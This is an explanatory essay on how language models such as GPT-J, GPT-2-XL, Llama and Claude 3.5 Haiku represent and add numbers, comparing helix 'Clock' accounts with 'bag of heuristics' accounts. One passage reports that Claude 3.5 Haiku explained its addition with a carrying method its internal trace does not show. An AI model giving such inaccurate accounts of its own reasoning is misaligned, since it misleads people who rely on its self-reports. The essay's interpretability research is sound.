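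Hindupur and colleagues then swapped parts of one number's vector with parts of a larger number's. Swapping only the component along the main direction made the model rank the number as if it were the larger one at 40 per cent of the relevant positions, but almost never changed the number it reported. Swapping everything else changed the reported number 92 per cent of the time and the ranking less than 3 per cent of the time. So one shape can include both a line for comparing numbers and a curved remainder for telling them apart. It is unknown whether GPT-J's helix is divided this way.

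The most systematic comparison of shapes so far, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), also favours keeping some kind of line. It covers the same three models on addition and multiplication. Using the vector at the equals sign, where the model assembles its answer, it compares how well different shapes describe quantities such as the two operands, their digits and the carries. The score rewards a close fit and penalises flexibility that the data don't need.

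A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes steadily as the number grows, won 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles with different periods, won 230, mostly for quantities without a linear trend of their own, such as last digits. A single circle won four and a plain one-period helix two. Kumar and colleagues regard the ribbon as a refinement of the helix. But they did not test whether it would beat the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, a helix with several periods.

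The shapes Kumar and colleagues found also capture only part of what the models use. Removing the directions a shape occupied, at most five, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while removing all the directions their probe had found lowered it by 12.6 points. An operand's shape may depend heavily on its digits, since removing the directions that encode its tens and units weakened the evidence for the shape in 99 of 124 cases.

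## How can a model add with circles?

If a model stores numbers as angles, it can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 37 is at 252° and 45 is at 180°. Together they make 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and 72° is the position of every number that ends in 2. The correct answer, 82, is one of them. The same steps work on all four circles of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J:

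| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 45 | Total, less full turns | Meaning for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | last two digits 82 |

The period-100 circle would be enough by itself if the angles were exact. If they are slightly off, the shorter periods determine the last digit, as they do for a single number.

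A model doesn't have to read the circles one at a time. It can give every possible answer *c* a score that combines them:

score(c) = Σ cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), summed over the periods T

Each cosine is 1 if *c* sits at the same point on that circle as the sum, and −1 if it sits on the opposite side. For 37 + 45, some of the scores are:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
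| 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 81 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 87 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The period-100 circle barely distinguishes 82 from 81, but the circles with shorter periods separate them easily. The numbers 72 and 92 are the hardest to distinguish from 82 because they differ from it only on the period-100 circle. Consistent with this, GPT-J's wrong answers are most often off by ten.

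### Sums above 100

The four circles fail on 63 + 58. On the period-100 circle, 63 is at 226.8° and 58 is at 208.8°. These angles add up to 435.6°, which is the same position as 75.6°. Both 21 and the correct answer, 121, are at that position. They also share a position on each of the other three circles, so both score 4.

One remedy is a longer period. With period 200, 63 is at 113.4° and 58 is at 104.4°. These angles add up to 217.8°, the position of 121, while 21 is on the opposite side of the circle, at 37.8°. Since two whole numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, their sum never wraps around this circle.

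The other remedy is a signal for size, such as the helix's linear term. It can be rough, because it only has to distinguish numbers as far apart as 21 and 121.

GPT-J may use a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how individual neurons raise and lower the logits of the numbers 0 to 198, and found that 200 was a common period. They suggest that it might separate numbers below 100 from those above. But a neuron that simply favoured smaller numbers would also have a lot of power at the longest period, so the spectrum isn't enough to distinguish a long period from a preference for smaller numbers.

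### Why adding angles takes multiplication

The model's vectors contain the cosine and sine of each angle, and adding those does not add the angles. On the period-100 circle, the cosines for 37 and 45 are −0.685 and −0.951. They add up to −1.636, which is not the cosine of any angle. The correct rules are

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The sines for 37 and 45 are 0.729 and 0.309, so the rules give

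cos = (−0.685)(−0.951) − (0.729)(0.309) = 0.426

sin = (0.729)(−0.951) + (−0.685)(0.309) = −0.905

These are the coordinates of the point at 295.2°, the position of 82.

Every term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. A network mostly multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results. These steps cannot multiply two inputs together, so the network has to do that in one of its nonlinear parts.

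Attention may do the multiplication, since the weight a head gives to a token can depend on one number while the content it copies depends on the other. A gated MLP, the kind in Llama 3.1 8B, could also do it, because it reads the vector in two separate ways and multiplies the results.

An ordinary MLP has no such operation, but it can build products out of squares, because

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4

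A model can approximate the squares with neurons that each add one bend to a graph. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives such a construction with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Eight of them can match *z*² to within 1/49 for all *z* between −1 and 1.

Scoring the candidates is easier. The same kind of identity turns cos(x + y − z) into cos(x + y) · cos z + sin(x + y) · sin z, where *z* is the angle of a candidate answer. Because cos z and sin z are the same for every prompt, the model can store them as fixed weights in its output matrix.

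### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers first found this method in networks far smaller than a language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A circle of 113 points suits this task because counting past 112 returns to 0, so 63 + 58 lands on the right answer, 8, without any correction.

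The trained network relied on five circles, which the numbers 0 to 112 go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. None of the circles has a period such as 2 or 10. Each number was a single symbol with no decimal digits, so nothing in the task favoured those periods.

Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the MLP's activations for each circle, one for the cosine of the summed angle and one for the sine. Along the cosine direction of the first circle, the activations followed

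44.6 · cos x · cos y − 43.6 · sin x · sin y

plus smaller terms. The identity predicts coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, so this is a close match. When the researchers kept only the ten directions for the five circles, the network's prediction error halved. When they removed those ten and kept everything else, it did worse than uniform guessing. This is much tighter evidence than anyone has for a large language model.

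Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm and showed that a similar network can learn a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave every token the same fixed attention and so could not use attention to multiply. Both put the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention used the different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

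The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two points, which needs no multiplication. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos((x − y)/2) · [cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)]

The midpoint between the points for 37 and 45 on the period-100 circle lies at 147.6°, half the sum of their angles, and at 0.97 of the distance from the centre to the edge. The network still has to double this angle to get 295.2°. Zhong and colleagues show that it can do so with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

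The weakness is in the factor cos((x − y)/2), which shrinks as the two points move apart. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction. On a period-100 circle this happens with both 10 and 60 and 20 and 70, so the circle can't distinguish their sums, 70 and 90. A circle with another period puts different pairs on opposite sides, so several circles together can handle pairs that one circle can't. The Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three.

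The size of the logits also indicated that the fixed-attention network used a Pizza. In a Pizza, the logit of the right answer should depend on the distance between the two numbers, but in a Clock it should not. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard the two as versions of the same algorithm. In both, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the only number that fits all the circles well. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. At this level of description, the score table for 37 + 45 would look much the same whichever way a network computed the angles.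 The distinction still matters for understanding what the individual layers do.

### Rough size and exact remainder in GPT-2-XL

Ordinary addition differs from these tasks because the answer must not wrap around. Zhou and colleagues studied how a language model handles this in a copy of GPT-2-XL that they had trained further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, and the model got 99.74 per cent of new questions right.

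They first applied the model's output matrix to its vectors after each of the 48 layers to see what it would have answered there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. The remaining layers gradually corrected it to the exact number.

Zhou and colleagues next applied the output matrix to each attention and MLP layer's contribution separately. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the right answer, which they call approximation. Others raised the logits of all numbers with the right remainder, which they call classification. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised those of numbers with the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

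The two kinds of contribution correspond to different frequencies. A wave with period 520 rises and falls once over the model's whole range of numbers, so it can mark only a broad region around 108. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 107 and 109 but not from other even numbers, such as 8. Zhou and colleagues found that adding the five strongest waves in the final logits was enough to put the peak at 108.

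To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered them out. They set the boundary between low and high frequencies at a period of 10.4, so the high frequencies include the periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The filter replaces each layer's output with the nearest vector that adds none of the unwanted waves to the number logits. The table shows the accuracy after filtering. The unfiltered model's accuracy was 99.74 per cent.

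| Layers filtered | Without low frequencies | Without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs' low frequencies and the attention layers' high frequencies matter most. The errors fit this reading. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, the answers were off by less than 6.

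The division of labour between attention and the MLPs is only partial, though. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them after the attention layers have lost theirs lowers it by another 51. The MLPs must therefore also carry some information about the remainder, but losing it matters little while attention still provides it. The low frequencies in attention show the same pattern, with smaller effects.

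In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed all but one wave. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer had the right parity 99.59 per cent of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the answer was wrong more than 96 per cent of the time, but the wrong answers clustered around the right one. They attribute the difference to the number of classes the model must choose among, which is 2 for period 2 and 520 for period 520. The long wave doesn't need to be accurate if shorter waves can determine the last few units.

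The same effect appears in Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that signal whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

### Why not add along a line?

Adding along GPT-J's fitted line gets fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right because the line isn't precise enough. A line seems simpler than a set of circles, since the positions of 37 and 45 would add up to the position of 82 without any products or wrapping around.

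The line's R² of 0.997 is less precise than it sounds. It leaves 0.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, which for the numbers 0 to 99 means a typical error of 1.6. When two numbers are added, their errors combine to give a typical error of about 2.2. The sum rounds to the right answer only if its error is below 0.5, which happens about 18 per cent of the time if the two errors are independent and normally distributed.

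The test was also lenient for the line, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with 50 coordinates per number, on the same 100 numbers that they then added.

Neighbouring numbers are much farther apart on a circle with a short period than on a line. If a period-10 circle is as wide as the line from 0 to 99 is long, neighbouring digits on the circle are about 31 times as far apart as neighbouring numbers on the line, so the same amount of noise does far less harm. The advantage in GPT-J must be smaller, because its short-period circles are smaller than its period-100 circle.

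Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the line to a slide rule, on which people add or multiply by measuring lengths, and the circles to decimal digits. They conjecture that models use circles because the redundancy protects against errors. The experiment supports this only in part, by showing that GPT-J could not get its accuracy from this line alone. It doesn't show why training produced circles. The line could still supply the rough size of a sum, since an error of 2 or 3 doesn't matter when the choice is between 21 and 121.

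### How GPT-J adds, stage by stage

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a version of the Clock algorithm, and they traced it through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. For the prompt "37+45=", the stages are:

1. The model forms a helix for 37 at the token "37" and another for 45 at the token "45".
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
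3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for 82, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few heads, turn that helix into a high logit for "82".

The evidence for the first stage is the helix fit at the number tokens. For the other stages, the researchers studied the last token, where the answer has to appear. They replaced the real vector there with a helix for the sum *a* + *b*. At some layers, this nine-term helix restored the answer better than an approximation by the first 27 principal components.

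They then used patching to find which components matter and what each does. A component's total effect is the change in the right answer's logit when its output is patched in. Part of that effect is direct, going straight from the output to the logits, and the rest is indirect, passing through later layers. A component with a mainly indirect effect is probably computing something that later layers use, while one with a mainly direct effect is writing the answer.

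#### The attention heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each layer. Patching in just 20 of them had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching in all 448. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they output and where the output goes:

| Heads | Number | Main layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14 | helices for *a* and *b*, mainly for later MLPs |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | helices for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, for later MLPs |
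| Sum heads | 5 | 24–26 | helix for *a* + *b*, straight to the logits |

To check this sorting, they replaced each head's output with the helices for its type and blocked the other routes. An operand head, for example, could output only the helices for *a* and *b*. The 20 simplified heads kept almost 80 per cent of the original heads' effect, and 70 per cent even when no mixed heads were allowed.

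Of the three types, only the mixed heads could take part in the addition itself, because the operand heads supply the inputs and the sum heads receive the result from earlier MLPs.

#### The MLPs and their neurons

Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, accounted for 95 per cent of the MLPs' total effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for the sum describes the MLPs' output increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19, the helix describes the output less well and the direct effect grows, as one would expect if these layers convert the helix into logits.

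Single neurons show the same change. The researchers estimated the importance of every neuron from its gradient and kept the top 4,587, about 1 per cent. With all the others fixed at their average values, the model still answered 80 per cent of prompts correctly. They then described the input to each of these neurons with one formula:

input(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

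Here *t* stands for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* in turn, and *T* for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each neuron, the formula uses a separate set of 27 strengths *c* and shifts *d* to describe the neuron's input on up to 10,000 sums.

When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. In the fits, the waves in *a* and *b* dominate in layers 14 to 18, and the waves in *a* + *b* dominate from layer 19 on.

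This is good evidence that the important neurons first receive waves for the two operands and later receive waves for their sum, so something in between must have combined them. Some caution is warranted, because the missing quarter of the performance shows that the neurons also respond to something the formula leaves out.

### Do attention layers or MLPs do the adding?

In the accounts of GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, both models add by combining long and short periods, but their attention layers and MLPs have different roles. In GPT-2-XL, the exact remainders come mainly from the attention layers, and the rough size comes from the MLPs. In GPT-J, the attention heads mostly move numbers between token positions, and the MLPs do the adding for every period.

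Differences in the models and tasks may explain some of this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL extra training on addition and used worded questions with numbers up to 260. Kantamneni and Tegmark used GPT-J without extra training, on bare sums of numbers below 100. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-J, with four worked examples in each prompt, and found peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs. But a spectrum of the outputs doesn't show which layers did the calculation.

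The methods also measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' filter removes only the waves that a layer's output would add directly to the number logits. An MLP could compute a remainder and write it in directions that don't directly affect the logits, and a later attention head could then copy it to the logits. The filter would make the MLP look unimportant for the remainder and the head look essential. GPT-J's five sum heads work roughly this way, taking the sum from earlier MLPs and passing it to the logits.

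The two accounts may therefore be compatible, with attention writing out remainders that MLPs have computed. Neither paper tests this. Testing it would require an experiment on GPT-2-XL that also traces indirect effects, or applying the frequency filters to GPT-J.

### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that helices for *a* and *b* enter a group of MLPs in GPT-J and a helix for *a* + *b* comes out. They suppose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies the waves. Their formula describes the neurons' inputs, so the products would have to form afterwards, when the neurons apply their nonlinear function and the MLP adds up the results.

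This gap matters because there are other ways besides the Clock to get from one set of helices to the other. The Pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle and ends with the angle of their sum. Many neurons that each respond to particular combinations of numbers might together produce a similar output. The patching results in GPT-J fit the Clock well, but they don't exclude these alternatives.

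Studies of small networks show what more direct evidence would look like. Nanda and colleagues could write down the product terms in their network's MLP, along with their coefficients. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) locates such terms in a network that receives pictures of two numbers and must generate a picture of the answer. The separate sines and cosines appear in its attention layers, and their products appear in the MLP that follows.

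The closest result so far in a language model comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose gated MLPs can multiply directly. Feucht and colleagues traced much of its addition to 28 neurons in one layer, whose outputs add up to the correct angle on each circle. In a textbook Clock, each neuron would respond to *a* on one side of the multiplication and *b* on the other. But on plain addition, both sides of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the neurons don't correspond one by one to the terms of the identities.

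Kantamneni and Tegmark's own evidence is also weakest in Llama. The helix for the sum restored less of the answer there than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, although the helix for a single number worked well. They suspect that Llama's gated MLPs allow other methods of addition, and accept that the Clock could be one of several methods even in a model that uses it.

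## Is addition one algorithm or a collection of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, explain arithmetic without circular representations, including in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. In their account, hundreds of neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the largest total increase. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

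### Finding and removing the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four arithmetic operations on numbers up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards, so they focused on the MLPs in those later layers. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

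They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plots with a list of patterns that they had drawn up by eye:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result has a given remainder | result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | result ends in 64 |
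| Equal operands | the two numbers are the same | 68 − 68, which favours "0" |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated values | 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counted as matching a pattern if the pattern predicted at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91 per cent of the selected neurons matched at least one pattern.

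The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. On prompts that fitted the heuristic's pattern, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other prompts. The drop was limited partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

In a second test, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a particular prompt and switched off the best-matching neurons across those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. But the selection used the correct result as well as the operands, so it picked out neurons that favour the right answer. Removing those neurons would also reduce accuracy in a model that used the Clock algorithm.

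### What the heuristics imply about generalisation

Nikankin and colleagues place their mechanism between an algorithm and memorisation. Each rule covers many sums, including ones the model may never have seen, but combining the rules isn't guaranteed to give the right answer.

Llama 3 8B's addition errors seem to depend on how strongly its rules act, not how many apply. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules applied, on average, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

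The same mechanism appears early in training. In Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000, the final heuristic neurons emerged gradually, and removing those relevant to a prompt lowered accuracy throughout. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely, and that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. They acknowledge that people chose the heuristic patterns, and that models with one digit per token might work differently.

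Deng reaches a similar conclusion about multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. The models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens and later add more complex ones, without learning the general procedure.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum, 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active at a time, and followed how the active features influenced one another. These features are easier to interpret than neurons, but the substitute reproduces the MLPs' outputs with an error of about 22 per cent, so the trace is incomplete.

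It shows two main paths:

- For the size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- For the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for that pair of digits, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This split between estimating the size and finding the last digit resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, where some layers computed the answer's approximate size and others its exact remainder.

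Interventions largely confirmed that the last-digit and size paths are separate. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 made it answer 91. Both answers are still in the nineties, but no simple rule explains both last digits.

When someone asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace for the original sum contains no such sequence. The model seems to have learned to explain addition from written explanations, separately from learning to add.

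The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. A model with ordinary neurons needs some intermediate step of this sort. Suppose a neuron's input is f(a) + g(b), with one contribution from each number, and the neuron is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, then

f(6) + g(9) + f(7) + g(8) > 0

Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of one term for each number, and the neuron fires only when that input is positive. If it fires for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, its input must also be positive for at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, because the same four terms make up both pairs of inputs. It would then also fire for a sum of 14 or 16, so it cannot pick out a sum of 15 directly from the two separate numbers. However, one neuron can pick out the pair 6 and 9, and a later neuron can combine the pairs that make 15.

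### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse more systematically. They gave three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations written as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. On multiplication, Llama 3 8B got 97 per cent right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent as word problems.

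For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in those layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction once the shared set was large enough, while removing them quickly destroyed it. Random sets of the same size had much less effect.

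Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The test is weaker than it looks, because the copying may simply transfer the finished answer. The correct answer is the same in both runs, and some of the copied activations come from layers where it is already readable.

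Even the shared neurons do not always play the same role in each format. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 75 per cent between any two formats.

These results count against the idea that the models memorise strings such as "36+59=". Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, also argue against simple recall, based on experiments with GPT-NeoX-20B. When they converted the model's internal vectors into predictions layer by layer, the correct answer to larger sums became prominent only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. For sums below 100, it could appear as early as layer 26. But a model could show this pattern whether it used the Clock or many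 heuristics.

### Two descriptions of one neuron

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same behaviour. Take a neuron that responds when a sum *s* leaves remainder 2 on division by 5. Its input could be the wave

cos(2π(s − 2)/5)

which is 1 for sums with remainder 2, 0.31 for remainders 1 and 3, and −0.81 for remainders 0 and 4. If the neuron is active only when the wave exceeds 0.5, it responds to remainder 2 and nothing else. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its input as a period-5 Fourier feature.

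The same applies to other heuristics. A rule about the last digit repeats every ten numbers. For sums below 199, even a rule about a range can come from a wave with period 200 that exceeds a threshold only near its peak. Adding up the neurons' support for each answer also resembles the scoring step of the Clock.

An addition table can produce the Clock's output without any neuron computing a trigonometric identity. Each pair of final digits could activate its own feature, which would then write the point for *a* + *b* on the period-10 circle. Such a table could be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to isolate in GPT-J's MLPs.

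Nikankin and colleagues also list heuristics based on remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, which don't follow from circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They accept that models use Fourier features but regard them as one part of a larger mechanism.

### Where the predictions differ

The two descriptions predict different results in some experiments, such as testing a model on numbers outside its training range. A general algorithm should still work on these numbers if the model represents them in the same way as those it was trained on, while a collection of heuristics should fail where training produced no suitable heuristic.

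GPT-J's accuracy on addition falls steeply with larger numbers. It answered 80.5 per cent of problems correctly with numbers below 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, but only 23 per cent with numbers up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues'. However, the prompts differed, and GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, so the Clock algorithm could fail there too. Llama 3 8B still answers 97 per cent correctly with numbers up to 300, but a large enough set of rules could also achieve this. Neither paper tests numbers that were missing from training, which would be decisive.

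If a model uses smooth waves, a curve fitted to its responses to some numbers should also predict its responses to the numbers in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark left some numbers out of their helix fit, and GPT-J's vectors for those numbers still followed the helix. But GPT-J had seen the omitted numbers in training, so this result shows that its encoding is regular, not that its method of addition is. Their wave formula for individual neurons is more direct evidence about the method. It fitted the more important neurons better, but it did not preserve all of the model's performance, so the model may also use other rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, has features for numbers that begin with 9. Those numbers (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999) do not recur at a fixed interval, so a few waves describe them badly.

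Removing part of the mechanism should also distinguish the accounts. In a textbook Clock, losing the period-2 circle would make it equally hard to tell odd and even sums from their neighbours, whereas removing a heuristic for even results should mainly harm even results. Nikankin and colleagues found roughly this selective damage, which is good evidence that the model divides the work among specialised neurons. It is weaker evidence against circles, because one set of neurons could respond to the even side of a period-2 feature and another set to the odd side. Removing only the first set would cause selective damage even if the feature were a perfect wave.

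Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long-period or the short-period components in GPT-2-XL, and the resulting errors fit the view that the model adds using periodic features. But a model with separate rules for size and last digit would make similar errors. A sharper test would remove a single circle and compare how much performance drops for each last digit and each pair of digits. A model that uses an addition table could fail on 6 + 9 but still solve 7 + 8, whereas a textbook Clock treats the two alike once it has added the angles, because both sum to 15.

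### Why Llama may use other methods

The answer may also depend on the model. The sum's helix fits less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark tentatively attribute to the model's gated MLPs. They also note that the Llama 3 8B neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' paper have different activation patterns from those they found in GPT-J.

A simple calculation shows how gating could help. For a subtraction with result *s*, suppose a gated neuron computes

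ReLU(s − 149) × (181 − s)

For whole numbers, this is positive only from 150 to 180. One gated neuron can therefore turn a straight-line estimate of size into a range heuristic. An ordinary neuron that reads the two operands separately can't do this, for the same reason that it can't pick out a sum of 15. Llama's gate uses a smoother function than ReLU but works on the same principle.

The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B fall into groups by period, so gating doesn't rule out circles. Nikankin and colleagues also found heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which aren't gated. But their knockouts had a stronger effect in Llama 3 70B than in those two models, where the helix for the sum works best.

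## Do other tasks and models use the same encoding?

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the features it uses for plain sums. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. The model also represents the 12 months on a circle, so it could in principle go halfway round from August to February without using periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

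### Months, weekdays and hours

The researchers asked the model about months, days of the week and times on a 24-hour clock, with steps of up to twice the length of each cycle. They also gave it plain addition problems using numbers from 1 to 100.

The model's errors are evidence against the idea that it finds answers by moving around a circle. It answered the month questions correctly every time when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 per cent of the time when the count passed into the next year. On a circle, counting four months from November should be no harder than counting four months from January. The model did even worse when the prompt stated the problem explicitly as addition modulo 7, 12 or 24.

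Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the vector at the last token to find where the answer forms. They looked for separate causal subspaces for the starting point (August), the step (six) and the answer (February). The results change abruptly at the MLP in layer 18 of 32. The table shows how often a swap within the best subspace changed the output as predicted.

| Task | Start, before the MLP | Step, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
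|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 points less often. This MLP therefore seems to take the two inputs and output something that determines the answer. The lower figures for plain addition suggest that the two numbers have already begun to mix before they reach it.

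The circle of months is easy to read at the token "August" throughout the network. At the last token, where the model combines August with six, no such circle appears until layers 22 to 25.

### Swapping vectors between sums and dates

Activity in the same layer doesn't prove that sums and dates share a mechanism, so the researchers took the vector from "6 + 8 =" and copied its coordinates in the two tasks' answer subspaces into an unrelated month question. If the model normally represents a sum at that point in a month question, later layers should turn the 14 into February. When the coordinates were copied at layer 18, this happened about as reliably as the model answers month questions unaided. For weekdays and hours, the method worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

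When the researchers made the swap in the other direction, copying coordinates from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8). Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so the copied coordinates could not have contained only the month. When the model gave the wrong month, as it does for "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the error must come from converting the total to a month.

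Some of the answers were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with dates because the totals are always small. That fits the circles they found, whose periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. If these answers are counted as correct, the swap from months to sums worked more than 60 per cent of the time.

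The weekday evidence is much less clear than the evidence from months and hours because it isn't obvious which number the model uses for Monday. The swaps fit best if Monday is 5, but a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

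### Steering with probes from plain addition

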